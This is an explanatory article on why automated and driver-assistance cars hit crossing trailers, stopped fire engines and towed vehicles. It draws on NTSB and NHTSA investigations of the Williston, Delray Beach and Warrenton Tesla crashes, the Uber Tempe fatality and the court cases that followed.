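# Familiar vehicles in unfamiliar configurations as a cause of automated driving crashes

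## How a driving system turns sensor data into a decision to brake

Driverless cars and cars using driver-assistance systems have hit common types of vehicles that were positioned or moving in unusual ways. Four situations recur in the records of these crashes. A tractor-trailer crosses the road ahead, and the side of its trailer spans the lane. A fire engine or police car is stopped in a travel lane while its crew deals with an earlier accident. A truck lies on its side with its roof or underside facing traffic. A tow truck pulls a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup doesn't point in the direction it is moving.

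A person looking at any of these scenes recognizes the vehicle at once. Each shows a common type of vehicle in an *unfamiliar configuration*, meaning a position, orientation, motion or setting that is rare for that type. An automated car processes its sensor data in a series of steps to decide whether to brake, and an unfamiliar configuration can cause errors at several of them.

### From sensors to brakes

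The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) divides an automated vehicle control system into sensors that assess the surroundings, processors that compute instructions, and servos that act on the vehicle's controls.

Driving systems mostly use three kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and fine detail but don't measure distance directly. Radar emits radio waves and times their echoes to measure distance, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. Lidar times laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, credits lidar with geometry, cameras with reading signs and traffic lights, and radar with tracking speed and working through rain, fog and dust in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully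 Autonomous Miles* (2026). Many cars don't have all three. For example, the Tesla that ran under a crossing trailer near Williston, Florida, in 2016 relied on camera and radar for its emergency braking.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a pipeline of separate modules. *Detection* determines that an object is present and where it is. *Classification* determines what kind of object it is, such as a car or a cyclist. *Tracking* links detections of the same object over time, which gives its speed, its direction of travel and its *heading* (the direction its body points). *Prediction* estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds. A planner then computes a path for the automated car that stays clear of the predicted positions, and a controller turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

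Many cars also have functions that act only when a crash seems near. *Forward collision warning* (FCW) warns the driver when a collision ahead seems likely. *Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) brakes by itself when a collision seems imminent.

### Where the chain breaks

The process can fail at the first step if the system doesn't detect an object. A camera-based detector typically scores parts of the image by how closely they resemble what it learned in training, and passes on only those that score high enough. If the side of a trailer scores too low, the later steps run as if the trailer were not there. In the Williston crash, the NTSB found no record that the car's system had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Tesla had designed the car's warning and emergency braking only for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane.

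A system can also detect an object and then discard it. Radar picks up signs, guard rails, bridges and parked cars, and a car that braked for all of them would endanger the traffic behind it. Designers guard against *false braking*, which is braking for something that is not an obstacle, with a *stationary-object filter*, logic that discounts sensor returns from things that are not moving. But the car approaches a fire engine stopped in its lane at the same speed as the overhead sign beyond it, so the filter can discount both. Other safeguards require sensors to agree. According to the NTSB, the Tesla's cruise control could brake for an object that the camera had detected but could not classify, but only if the radar had detected it too.

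The clearest example of the effects of misclassification comes from a different type of crash. In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber gave the NTSB the car's data, and investigators built a timeline of how the software had classified her and predicted her path.

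| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
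| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

Uber's software detected the pedestrian early and kept tracking her until the crash. The failure came from how it classified her, because it used an object's class to forecast its motion. If it classified an object in a travel lane as a vehicle, it assigned the object the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", treated it as static, and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's way. Each time the class changed, the software also dropped the object's earlier positions from the forecast, so it could not use the pedestrian's several seconds of steady walking towards the car's lane to predict her path. Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history after a change of class.

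A wrong path can follow from a correct class too. Cars ordinarily go roughly where they point, so heading is a good clue to where a vehicle will be in two seconds. For a pickup on a tow hook it is a bad one. Waymo (2024) put its collisions with the towed pickup down to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which made the software mispredict the pickup's motion. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), gives the same failure: wrong prediction of a vehicle that stayed at an angle to the one pulling it and did not track behind it. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States and oversees recalls.)

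### Late braking and the stopping distance

Even a correct forecast is useless if it comes too late. The distance a car needs in order to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration. The first term is the ground covered during the delay, the second the braking itself. Take a car at 110 km/h, which is 30.6 m/s, with a delay of 1 second and braking at 8 m/s². It covers 30.6 m before it slows at all and another 58.3 m while braking, about 89 m in total. At that speed 89 m is 2.9 seconds of travel.

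A deceleration of 8 m/s² is hard braking on a dry road. Uber had capped its system at 7 m/s², while the Tempe police judged the car capable of about 9 m/s² on that stretch. The NTSB gives 0.5 g, or 4.9 m/s², as the most that the Williston Tesla's adaptive cruise control would apply to keep its following distance. At 110 km/h, braking at that rate instead of 8 m/s² lengthens the stopping distance from 89 m to about 126 m. Late recognition also leaves too little room to stop. A car travelling at 110 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² still hits a stationary truck at about 77 km/h if its system recognises the truck only 60 m ahead.

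The formula also gives the last moment at which the car in Tempe could have braked to a stop before hitting the pedestrian. At about 20 m/s, with a 1-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car needed roughly 49 m to stop. It was that far from her about 2.6 seconds before impact, three seconds after the radar first detected her. The true limit came somewhat earlier because brakes also need time to build up force. The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

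After detecting an emergency, the system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in so that the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres, a concern similar to the one behind stationary-object filters. When the second ended, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because it was designed to use the hardest permitted braking only when it could still avoid a collision.

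### Why a model can recognise a truck from behind and miss it from the side

Most modern detectors and classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, and the network can use any visual pattern that separates trucks from everything else in those examples. Because cars mostly follow trucks, pictures of trucks taken from cars probably show many rear doors, tail lamps and pairs of tyres above a dark strip of shadow. The roof of a box truck lying on its side is a large pale rectangle with none of these features.

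People connect the sight of an overturned truck with that of an upright one because they think of a truck as a solid object that can be turned over. A network trained on enough varied examples may learn something similar, but training doesn't require it to. If the examples contain no overturned trucks, failing to recognize them doesn't increase the network's training error.

Engineers call an input *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the examples used to train a model. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish inputs outside a system's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions it was designed for, from inputs that are inside the domain but rare in the training data. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but appears in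 only a few training images, so the model may not have learned it. An overturned truck on a motorway is like the rare European sign. Trucks and motorways are both part of the domain, so keeping the car on the roads it was designed for does not prevent it from encountering an overturned truck.

The distinction between semantic shift and covariate shift matters more for the remedies. In a *semantic shift*, a new category appears. In a *covariate shift*, the categories stay the same but the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, while the probability of each label given the input, $p(y|x)$, does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A truck on its side is also a covariate shift, since the right label is still "truck". *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of methods for flagging strange inputs,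 finds that the field focuses mostly on semantic shift. The stock example is a kangaroo that wanders in front of a car trained on city streets. A monitor designed to detect new categories may also detect an overturned truck, but it was not designed for that purpose.

### Systems that learn several steps together

The pipeline of separate modules describes older systems better than current ones. Developers now often train perception, prediction and planning jointly, which is called "end-to-end" learning. During training, the error in the final driving output passes back through every stage, so the internal representations adapt to driving as a whole rather than to a subtask such as drawing boxes around cars. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla scrapped its older code for such a design, and Waymo's approach is closer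 to it than Tesla's fans tend to think.

The label "end-to-end" is used loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of these designs, points out that they still have a structure, with parts coupled around the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that the company trains end to end but that still outputs explicit objects, which help a separate layer check each proposed path before the car follows it.

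Joint training removes some weaknesses in how modules connect. The Uber software dropped a pedestrian's history each time it changed her label because of how its designers had connected two modules, and a network that passes richer signals between its parts need not have that flaw. But a jointly trained network still depends on examples. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a first phase of training in which the model imitates human drivers, and they concede that it can perform poorly in rare cases because the relevant examples are sparse or missing. A second phase adds recorded and synthetic edge cases, which they expect to make driving safer in those situations. That is plausible, but the second phase helps with overturned trucks only to the extent that the added cases include overturned trucks or something similar enough.

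Waymo also uses a vision-language model for scenes far outside the usual training data. This network draws on broad knowledge learned from text to interpret images. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control, so in an emergency that leaves three seconds to react, the system has to rely on the faster perception network alone.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both at once while a human supervises at all times. *Driver assistance* below means Level 2. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, though Level 3, unlike Levels 4 and 5, can require a human to take over on request.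 An *automated driving system*, such as the one in a driverless taxi, does the whole task within set limits with nobody supervising from the driver's seat. AEB is separate from these levels, and a car at any level may have it.

SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a one-page chart for the public, states that at Level 2 the person in the driver's seat is driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals". So when a driver-assistance car hits a fire engine, we need to explain both why the software failed and whether the driver was watching, and if not, why not. The NTSB noted in its Williston report that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks that require passive vigilance. The operator's attention also mattered in the Tempe crash, because Uber was still testing its automated system and had put her behind the wheel to oversee it. She was looking down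 until about a second before the crash.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorted 467 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, into three groups. In one group, of 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That count covers obstacles of every sort, so it does not give a rate for unfamiliar configurations.

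## Accident investigations of cars that drove under crossing trailers

Two federal agencies separately investigated the Williston crash and published their reasoning. They agreed on nearly all the facts but drew quite different conclusions.

### Williston, Florida, May 2016

At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, a 2015 Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A, a four-lane divided road with ordinary intersections. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering and holding the speed. A truck with a 53-foot refrigerated trailer came from the opposite direction and turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h), in a 65 mph zone, and went underneath. The trailer tore off the car's roof, and the car continued for about 910 feet, going through two fences and hitting a utility pole. The car's driver, Joshua Brown,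 died, and the truck driver was unhurt.

The trailer's height made the crash lethal. Its lower edge passed over the bonnet and hit the car at the windscreen, so the structures designed to absorb a frontal impact absorbed almost none of it. The car lost so little speed under the trailer that its airbags deployed only when it hit the pole, 8.4 seconds later. The trailer had no side guards, and US rules did not require any. The NTSB doubted that guards would have changed the outcome, because they are typically tested at only 35 mph.

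Both drivers had enough time to see and respond to each other. The NTSB used the shape of the hill west of the intersection to calculate a sight distance of 1,132 feet (345 m), which gave them up to 10.4 seconds. NHTSA's crash investigators checked this at the site with a similar car and truck. Herrera (2018) reports in *Special Crash Investigations Program* that a person at the Tesla driver's eye height could see the top of the truck from 1,417 feet and all of it from 961 feet, and that the agency concluded the driver had at least seven seconds to act. Even a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react and then braked at 8 m/s² would have stopped in about 150 m, less than half the NTSB's sight distance.

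The car recorded no input from Brown after he raised the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a "Hold Steering Wheel" message seven times, and six of those times it went on to sound a chime. Each time, he then touched the wheel and the warning timer restarted. The system allowed him to go nearly six minutes without a detected hand on the wheel, his longest such stretch.

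According to the car's record, the cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, so it was working in the ordinary sense. It detected none in the last 95 seconds. Collision warning and emergency braking were both switched on, but neither activated.

### Two routes to braking

The car could brake for an obstacle in two ways. The first applied to vehicles ahead in the same lane, which excludes a truck crossing the lane at an angle. The second worked only with cruise control on and applied to objects the camera could not classify. In principle, the second could have braked for the side of a trailer, but only if the radar also detected it.

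NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report from the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, states more broadly that the system needed agreement from both sensors before starting any automatic braking.

The attraction of such a rule is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm in 1 of every 100 harmless scenes, and the errors are independent. A car that needs both sensors brakes falsely in 1 scene out of 10,000. The price is paid on real obstacles. If the camera detects an obstacle with probability $p_c$ and the radar with probability $p_r$, the car brakes with probability

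$$p = p_c \, p_r$$

Each sensor might detect the back of a car with probability 0.95, which gives a product of 0.90. If each sensor detects an object only one time in five, the product is 0.04. The rule therefore reduces detection slightly for familiar targets and much more for unfamiliar ones.

The side of a trailer was a poor target for both sensors. The camera system's Mobileye chip classified targets using a large set of images of the rears of vehicles. NHTSA concluded that the side of a tractor-trailer would not count as a "true" target in that dataset. The label "truck" still applied, but the view was out-of-distribution.

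The radar's difficulty was geometric. A vehicle crossing at right angles adds almost nothing to the closing speed that radar measures. If the car moves at $v_c$ and the truck crosses at $v_t$, with the truck at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, the closing speed is

$$v_r = v_c \cos\theta + v_t \sin\theta$$

A road sign at the same angle returns $v_c \cos\theta$, so a moving truck's return differs only by the second term. For a truck crossing at 11 mph and within 3 degrees of straight ahead, that term is less than 0.6 mph. The echo therefore looks like one from a stationary object, which designers program systems to discount. Tracking the object's sideways motion is of limited help, because at 11 mph some part of a 53-foot trailer is directly ahead for more than three seconds. NHTSA likewise noted that the radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same lengthwise direction as the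 Tesla, whereas this truck was crossing its path.

Nobody established which sensor failed at Williston, or whether both did. The images investigators recovered from the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event, so there is no picture of the trailer from the car's camera. The car also lacked a standard event data recorder, and only Tesla had the software to read what the car had stored, so the NTSB depended on the company for its data. The account of the mechanism is a good inference from how the system was built, but it is still an inference.

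### The white trailer and the bright sky

Most people who remember this crash remember a different explanation, from Tesla's statement of 30 June 2016, which WRAL TechWire reprinted in full. The company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against ...". It also mentioned the trailer's high ride height and the "extremely rare circumstances of the impact".

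Tesla was guessing in half of that sentence, because the car's data could not show where Brown was looking. The NTSB later concluded that he was inattentive for reasons it could not determine. He had a laptop, a monitor and a phone in the car. Investigators found no evidence that he was using any of them, though damage made the examination of the phone and one laptop inconclusive.

The part about the camera is harder to judge. The evidence is against the common interpretation that the sun dazzled it. The car was heading east in the late afternoon, with the sun high and behind it. The weather was clear, and a witness who had been driving behind the truck told investigators that glare was not a problem. But a trailer's white side in full sunlight might still be hard to distinguish from a pale sky because of low contrast, and the NTSB did not test for that.

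The slope of the road gives reason to doubt even the low-contrast version. The car was coming down a grade of about 2.15 percent. At 330 feet from the trailer, roughly the last point from which hard braking could have stopped it, the car was some 7 feet higher than the intersection, and a windscreen camera sits another 4 or 5 feet above the road. From that height, anything in the intersection lower than about 11.5 feet would appear below the horizon. A box trailer is usually about 13.5 feet tall, so most of the white side would have appeared against the road and the land beyond it, with only a strip along the top against the sky. This rough calculation treats the grade as uniform, but the error would have to be large to put most of the trailer against the sky.

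Radar does not detect colour. Soon after the crash became public, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that the car's radar "tunes out" objects such as overhead road signs so that the car doesn't stop for no reason, according to *Tesla working on Autopilot radar changes after crash* (2016), an Associated Press report carried by The Jordan Times. The tweet later disappeared. Experts told the AP that the radar had therefore probably overlooked the trailer. Musk was describing a general design choice and did not cite data from the crash, but his remark fits NHTSA's later account much better than the company's statement does.

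In September 2016 Tesla announced a software update that was meant to fix this. A company post, reproduced in Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, explained that when a sign stands on a rise or a bridge crosses a dip in the road, the radar echo often looks like a collision course, and satellite positioning isn't accurate enough in height to tell whether the car will pass beneath. Tesla's solution was "fleet learning", in which cars would at first only record where radar detected stationary objects, compare when they would have braked with what their drivers did, and upload the results. If several cars drove safely past an object, the system could learn not to brake for it. *Tesla Autopilot updates to cut accidents by half, says Musk* (Burgess, 2016) quoted Musk as saying that the new software would brake "no matter what the object is", with a truck crossing the road as one of his examples.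 Fortune (2016) reported a similar promise for "anything metallic or dense".

The NTSB concluded that the car's automation "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path". That finding does not depend on the white trailer being hard to see against the sky. With better contrast, the camera might have detected an unclassified object, but the system would still have needed a matching radar detection. The trailer's color therefore explains at most one of the two missed detections, the camera's.

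### Probable cause, and no defect

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first listed the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way, combined with the car driver's inattention. It attributed that inattention to overreliance on the automation and found that it kept him from reacting to the truck. The board said Autopilot's design contributed to the overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance and warnings advised against.

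Descriptions of the crash as a failure of machine vision tend to leave out the truck driver, whom the Florida Highway Patrol cited. He refused to be interviewed by the NTSB but gave NHTSA's investigators two versions of events, which Herrera summarises. In the first, he had not seen the Tesla. In the second, he had come to a full stop, seen no vehicles and begun his turn before he noticed the car coming over the crest, and he thought he had time to finish. The witness behind him, however, said that the Tesla had crested the hill before the truck began to turn. The truck driver's blood contained THC, the active ingredient of marijuana, but the NTSB could not determine whether it had impaired him.

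NHTSA considered only whether the cars had a safety defect, and it closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding one. It reasoned that emergency braking in cars up to model year 2016 was meant to avoid rear-end collisions. By that standard, the Tesla performed as designed. The agency had asked a dozen manufacturers and several large suppliers, and none said that their systems were designed to brake for crossing traffic. Its own track tests after the crash were consistent with this. In 2011, an industry research project had tested crossing-path braking and found that the systems usually recognised the target "very late or not at all". Its engineers worried that tuning the systems to respond would produce more false braking.

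Both agencies found that the system was not designed to detect crossing trucks and did not detect this one. NHTSA concluded that the system had not malfunctioned, while the NTSB concluded that it should not have been available on a road with crossing trucks. According to the owner's manual, drivers should use Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, which have ramps and no crossing traffic. The software did not enforce this limit. It classified US-27A as a "preferred roadway" and would have let the car go up to 90 mph there. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify that they do. Board member Christopher Hart added that the manual was ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway, and that very few owners read manuals.

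NHTSA did not clear Tesla as fully as people have since suggested. The agency wrote that closing the case "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists". It also called distractions of more than seven seconds uncommon but foreseeable, and accepted that manufacturers must design for inattentive drivers. It was satisfied that Tesla had done so, partly because the company had since shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel and begun locking out those who ignored the alerts. Mobileye said that it had warned Tesla before Autopilot's release not to allow hands-off use. Tesla called Mobileye's statements inaccurate, and according to an Associated Press report, *US ends probe of Tesla fatal crash without seeking recall* (2017), NHTSA evaluated them and still found no defect.

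In its closing report, NHTSA calculated that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment per mile fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer. According to a footnote, the rate covers all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it doesn't isolate Autopilot's effect while in use. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* (2019), a critique of the underlying data, rejected the figure outright.

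### Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019

NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the same kind of crash almost three years after Williston and about 250 miles to the south-east. At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a 2018 Tesla Model 3 was going south on US Highway 441 at 69 mph. A truck came out of a farm's access road on the right, slowed at the stop sign without stopping, and started across the highway at about 11 mph. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver, Jeremy Banner. The car then coasted for another 1,680 feet.

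Unlike the Williston crash, this one happened before sunrise. The sun rises at about 6:40 in south Florida on that date, so there was no brightly lit sky behind the trailer to make it hard to see. A bright sky may have contributed to the Williston crash, but a car can fail in the same way without one.

Autopilot had been on only briefly before the Delray Beach crash. Banner switched on the cruise control and then Autosteer about ten seconds before the collision, according to the appeals court that later heard the case. Levin (2019), in *Latest fatal Tesla crash involves Autopilot*, reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that he apparently wasn't steering for the last eight seconds. One could blame the Williston crash on a system that let the driver take his hands off the wheel for minutes at a time, but the usual kind of hands-off timer would not have helped at Delray Beach, because even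 the United Nations rule that the NTSB had cited in 2017 as a stricter model allows 15 seconds without hands before the first warning.

The crash also shows how little time a car has to brake for a crossing truck. At 11 mph, the truck covered about 16 feet per second. If the car hit the truck about 45 feet behind its front bumper, as at Williston, the front of the truck entered the lane 2.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 87 m away. With the one-second delay and braking at 8 m/s² assumed earlier, a car needs 90 m to stop from 69 mph. If the car had begun to respond then, it would have hit the truck at less than 20 mph instead of 69 mph. Waiting another second to be sure would have lost most of that reduction in speed.

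Musk had said in 2016 that the new software would brake for a truck crossing the road. The Delray Beach crash is an imperfect test of that claim, which concerned the older Model S and Model X, and Mobileye had since stopped supplying Tesla. In a sense this makes the crash more informative, because a later model with a camera system from a different developer still did not brake for the side of a trailer.

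The NTSB again attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. In 2017 it had said that Autopilot's design contributed to the driver's overreliance. This time it said the design had contributed to the crash, as had Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was made for. It also faulted NHTSA for never developing a method of checking such limits, which the board had asked for after the Williston crash. IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* called faulting NHTSA an unusual step for one federal agency to take against another.

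### Warrenton, Virginia, July 2023

On 19 July 2023, Pablo Teodoro III was driving a Tesla Model Y on US Route 29 at Opal, south of Warrenton, when a tractor-trailer pulled out of a truck stop. The car hit the side of the trailer and went underneath, and Teodoro died. The truck driver was charged with reckless driving, Northern Virginia Magazine reported. The county sheriff's office got a search warrant for the car's event data recorder and found that Autopilot was in use and the car was doing 70 mph in a 45 mph zone, according to The Independent. This news came a day before the recall of more than two million Teslas over Autopilot, according to Law & Crime's *Tesla Autopilot discovered on just before deadly high-speed crash*.

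The evidence from Warrenton is much more limited than the NTSB's, because an event data recorder stores data such as speed and braking in the seconds around a crash, not how the software interpreted the trailer. Tesla began leaving radar out of new North American Model Ys in 2021, so the rule about camera and radar may not have applied. Warrenton shows that the outcome recurred, but it can't show whether the mechanism was the same.

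| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 | Warrenton, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 | Model Y |
| Speed | 74 mph in a 65 zone | 69 mph in a 55 zone | 70 mph in a 45 zone |
| Truck | Turning left across the car's lanes | Crossing from a farm road | Pulling out of a truck stop |
| Truck driver | Cited for failure to yield | Failed to yield, per the NTSB | Charged with reckless driving |
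| Who examined the data | NTSB and NHTSA | NTSB | County sheriff |

The Associated Press counted the death in Warrenton as the third since 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran under a crossing trailer (Newsday, 2023). This count doesn't show how often Autopilot fails to brake in time for a crossing truck. It leaves out the crashes that people survived, and there is no accident report when the car does brake in time.

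Three such crashes make it less likely that Williston was caused only by an unusual combination of light and paint, or by a fault in one supplier's camera. They also suggest that the type of road mattered. All three happened on multi-lane highways that trucks could enter or cross at ground level, and in all three the car was speeding. Before drivers first enabled Autosteer, Tesla told them it was designed for highways with "no cross-traffic". Software that enforced this restriction would have kept Autosteer off at Williston and Delray Beach, and very probably at Warrenton, without any improvement in what the camera could recognise. The cars might still have crashed, since two of the three truck drivers had pulled out in front of traffic moving well above the speed limit, and the car drivers might have been just as inattentive without Autosteer.

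### What the courts decided

Banner's estate sued Tesla, and for a while the case looked likely to produce a ruling on this point. In November 2023, Florida trial judge Reid Scott allowed the estate to seek punitive damages. Fox Business' *Judge finds Elon Musk, Tesla likely knew about potentially deadly Autopilot defect* reported that Scott called the Williston crash "eerily similar" to Banner's and thought it reasonable to conclude that Tesla was "acutely aware" of Autopilot's problem with cross traffic.

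An appeals court reversed that ruling in February 2025. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Kuntz (2025) explained for the court that Florida law reserves punitive damages for negligence on the level of criminal manslaughter. The evidence indicated that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards, and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. The court also held that Tesla could not be liable for leaving out technology that it had never advertised and that "did not exist".

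That last argument is stronger for the complaint about braking than for the complaint about where Autopilot could be used. Reliable braking for crossing trucks may well not have existed, though NHTSA's survey of manufacturers stopped at model year 2016 and Banner's car was a 2018. Software that could identify the type of road did exist. The NTSB had pointed out in 2017 that Tesla was already using satellite positioning and map data to set speed limits for Autopilot. The trial judge had listed the failure to restrict Autopilot to roads without cross traffic as a separate ground, but the appeals court did not discuss it separately.

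The reversal applied only to punitive damages. Sri reported in *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit* that the estate's negligence and strict liability claims were still pending when Tesla settled them confidentially in July 2025. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether a car that cannot detect a crossing trailer is defective.

A jury did consider a related crash a few weeks later, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where the obstacle was a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes how a Model S on a two-lane county road in Key Largo ran a stop sign at a T-intersection in 2019 and hit the Tahoe, parked on the far side, at around 60 mph. The driver was looking for a dropped phone. According to DW, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, making its share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200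 million in punitive damages. Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (February 2026) reports that the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

Tesla appealed. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (July 2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, which sides with Tesla, argues that the punitive award violates Florida law because the jury held the driver primarily responsible and Tesla did nothing reprehensible. In the Banner case, a Florida appeals court did not let the estate seek punitive damages over the same driver-assistance system, so the federal judges must decide whether a jury applying Florida law could award them.

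## The federal defect investigation into crashes with stopped emergency vehicles

In August 2021 NHTSA opened a defect investigation, PE21-020, into Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles while Autopilot was on. IndustryWeek's *US Opens Probe of Tesla Autopilot after 11 Crashes* (2021) reported eleven such crashes since 2018, one of them fatal and seven with injuries. The crashes happened despite flares, road cones and illuminated arrow signs.

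A parked fire engine is a different kind of obstacle from a crossing trailer. The car usually approaches it from behind or at an angle, since crews often park the engine diagonally to shield people working on the road. The engine is large, reflective and covered in lights (laboratory experiments have since looked at whether the flashing itself interferes with a camera). It is unfamiliar mainly because it is stationary in a lane where everything else is moving at 65 mph.

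### Late warnings and late braking

In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. Fortune (2022) reported that it by then covered 830,000 cars and 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs. Those crashes had injured 15 people and killed one.

If Autosteer had worked only on controlled-access highways, the roads Tesla designed it for, it would have been off in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. That restriction would not prevent a crash into a fire engine parked on such a highway.

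NHTSA found that the scene would have been visible to a driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 70 mph, a car covers 250 m in that time. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 140 m to stop.

In most of the sixteen crashes, forward collision warning sounded just before impact, and in about half, automatic emergency braking slowed the car. Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, on average. In most of the crashes, then, some part of the car's software had detected an obstacle, contrary to the common summary that Autopilot couldn't see fire engines, but it had done so far too late. One second before impact, a car at 70 mph is 31 m away, and even if it brakes at 8 m/s² from that point, it still hits at 49 mph.

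When the system hands back control at that point, the driver can do nothing useful. The handover also doesn't exempt the crash from reporting, because NHTSA's order for Level 2 systems covers serious crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds.

### Why software discounts things that don't move

Radar gets closing speed from the shift in an echo's frequency, known as the Doppler shift. For a radar transmitting at frequency $f$ and an object closing at $v_r$, the shift is

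$$\Delta f = \frac{2 f v_r}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Car radars commonly transmit at about 77 GHz. If a car doing 70 mph follows one doing 60, they close at 10 mph and the shift is about 2.3 kHz. Nothing fixed to the ground straight ahead can produce that number, so the moving car stands out from its surroundings by frequency alone. A parked fire engine produces a shift of about 16 kHz, and so does every sign, bridge and parked car in roughly the same direction.

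The software then has to separate them by position, which is hard at a distance. The underside of a bridge 4.9 m above the road is only about 2.5 degrees above a bumper-mounted radar 100 m away, and many car radars measure vertical angles poorly or not at all. Bends cause a similar problem horizontally. On a curve with a radius of 600 m, the road 100 m ahead has shifted about 8 m to the side, more than two lane widths, so a car parked safely on the shoulder can be directly in front of the radar.

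These ambiguities shrink as the car gets closer. At 20 m, the bridge is 12 degrees up, while the fire engine is still straight ahead. But a car traveling at 70 mph covers 20 m in 0.6 seconds, which plausibly explains why the Teslas' warnings and braking came so late. This explanation is an inference, because NHTSA sorted the crashes by what happened on the road and did not trace them to particular steps in the software.

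The clearest account of such a filter concerns a different manufacturer, Ford. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. Above 65 mph, the system is designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle, even one it has detected. (NHTSA puts the cut-off at 62 mph.) "Stationary" means that the car's sensors have never interpreted the object as moving. The filter therefore applies to a fire engine that parked ten minutes earlier, but not to a car that brakes to a halt while the system is tracking it.

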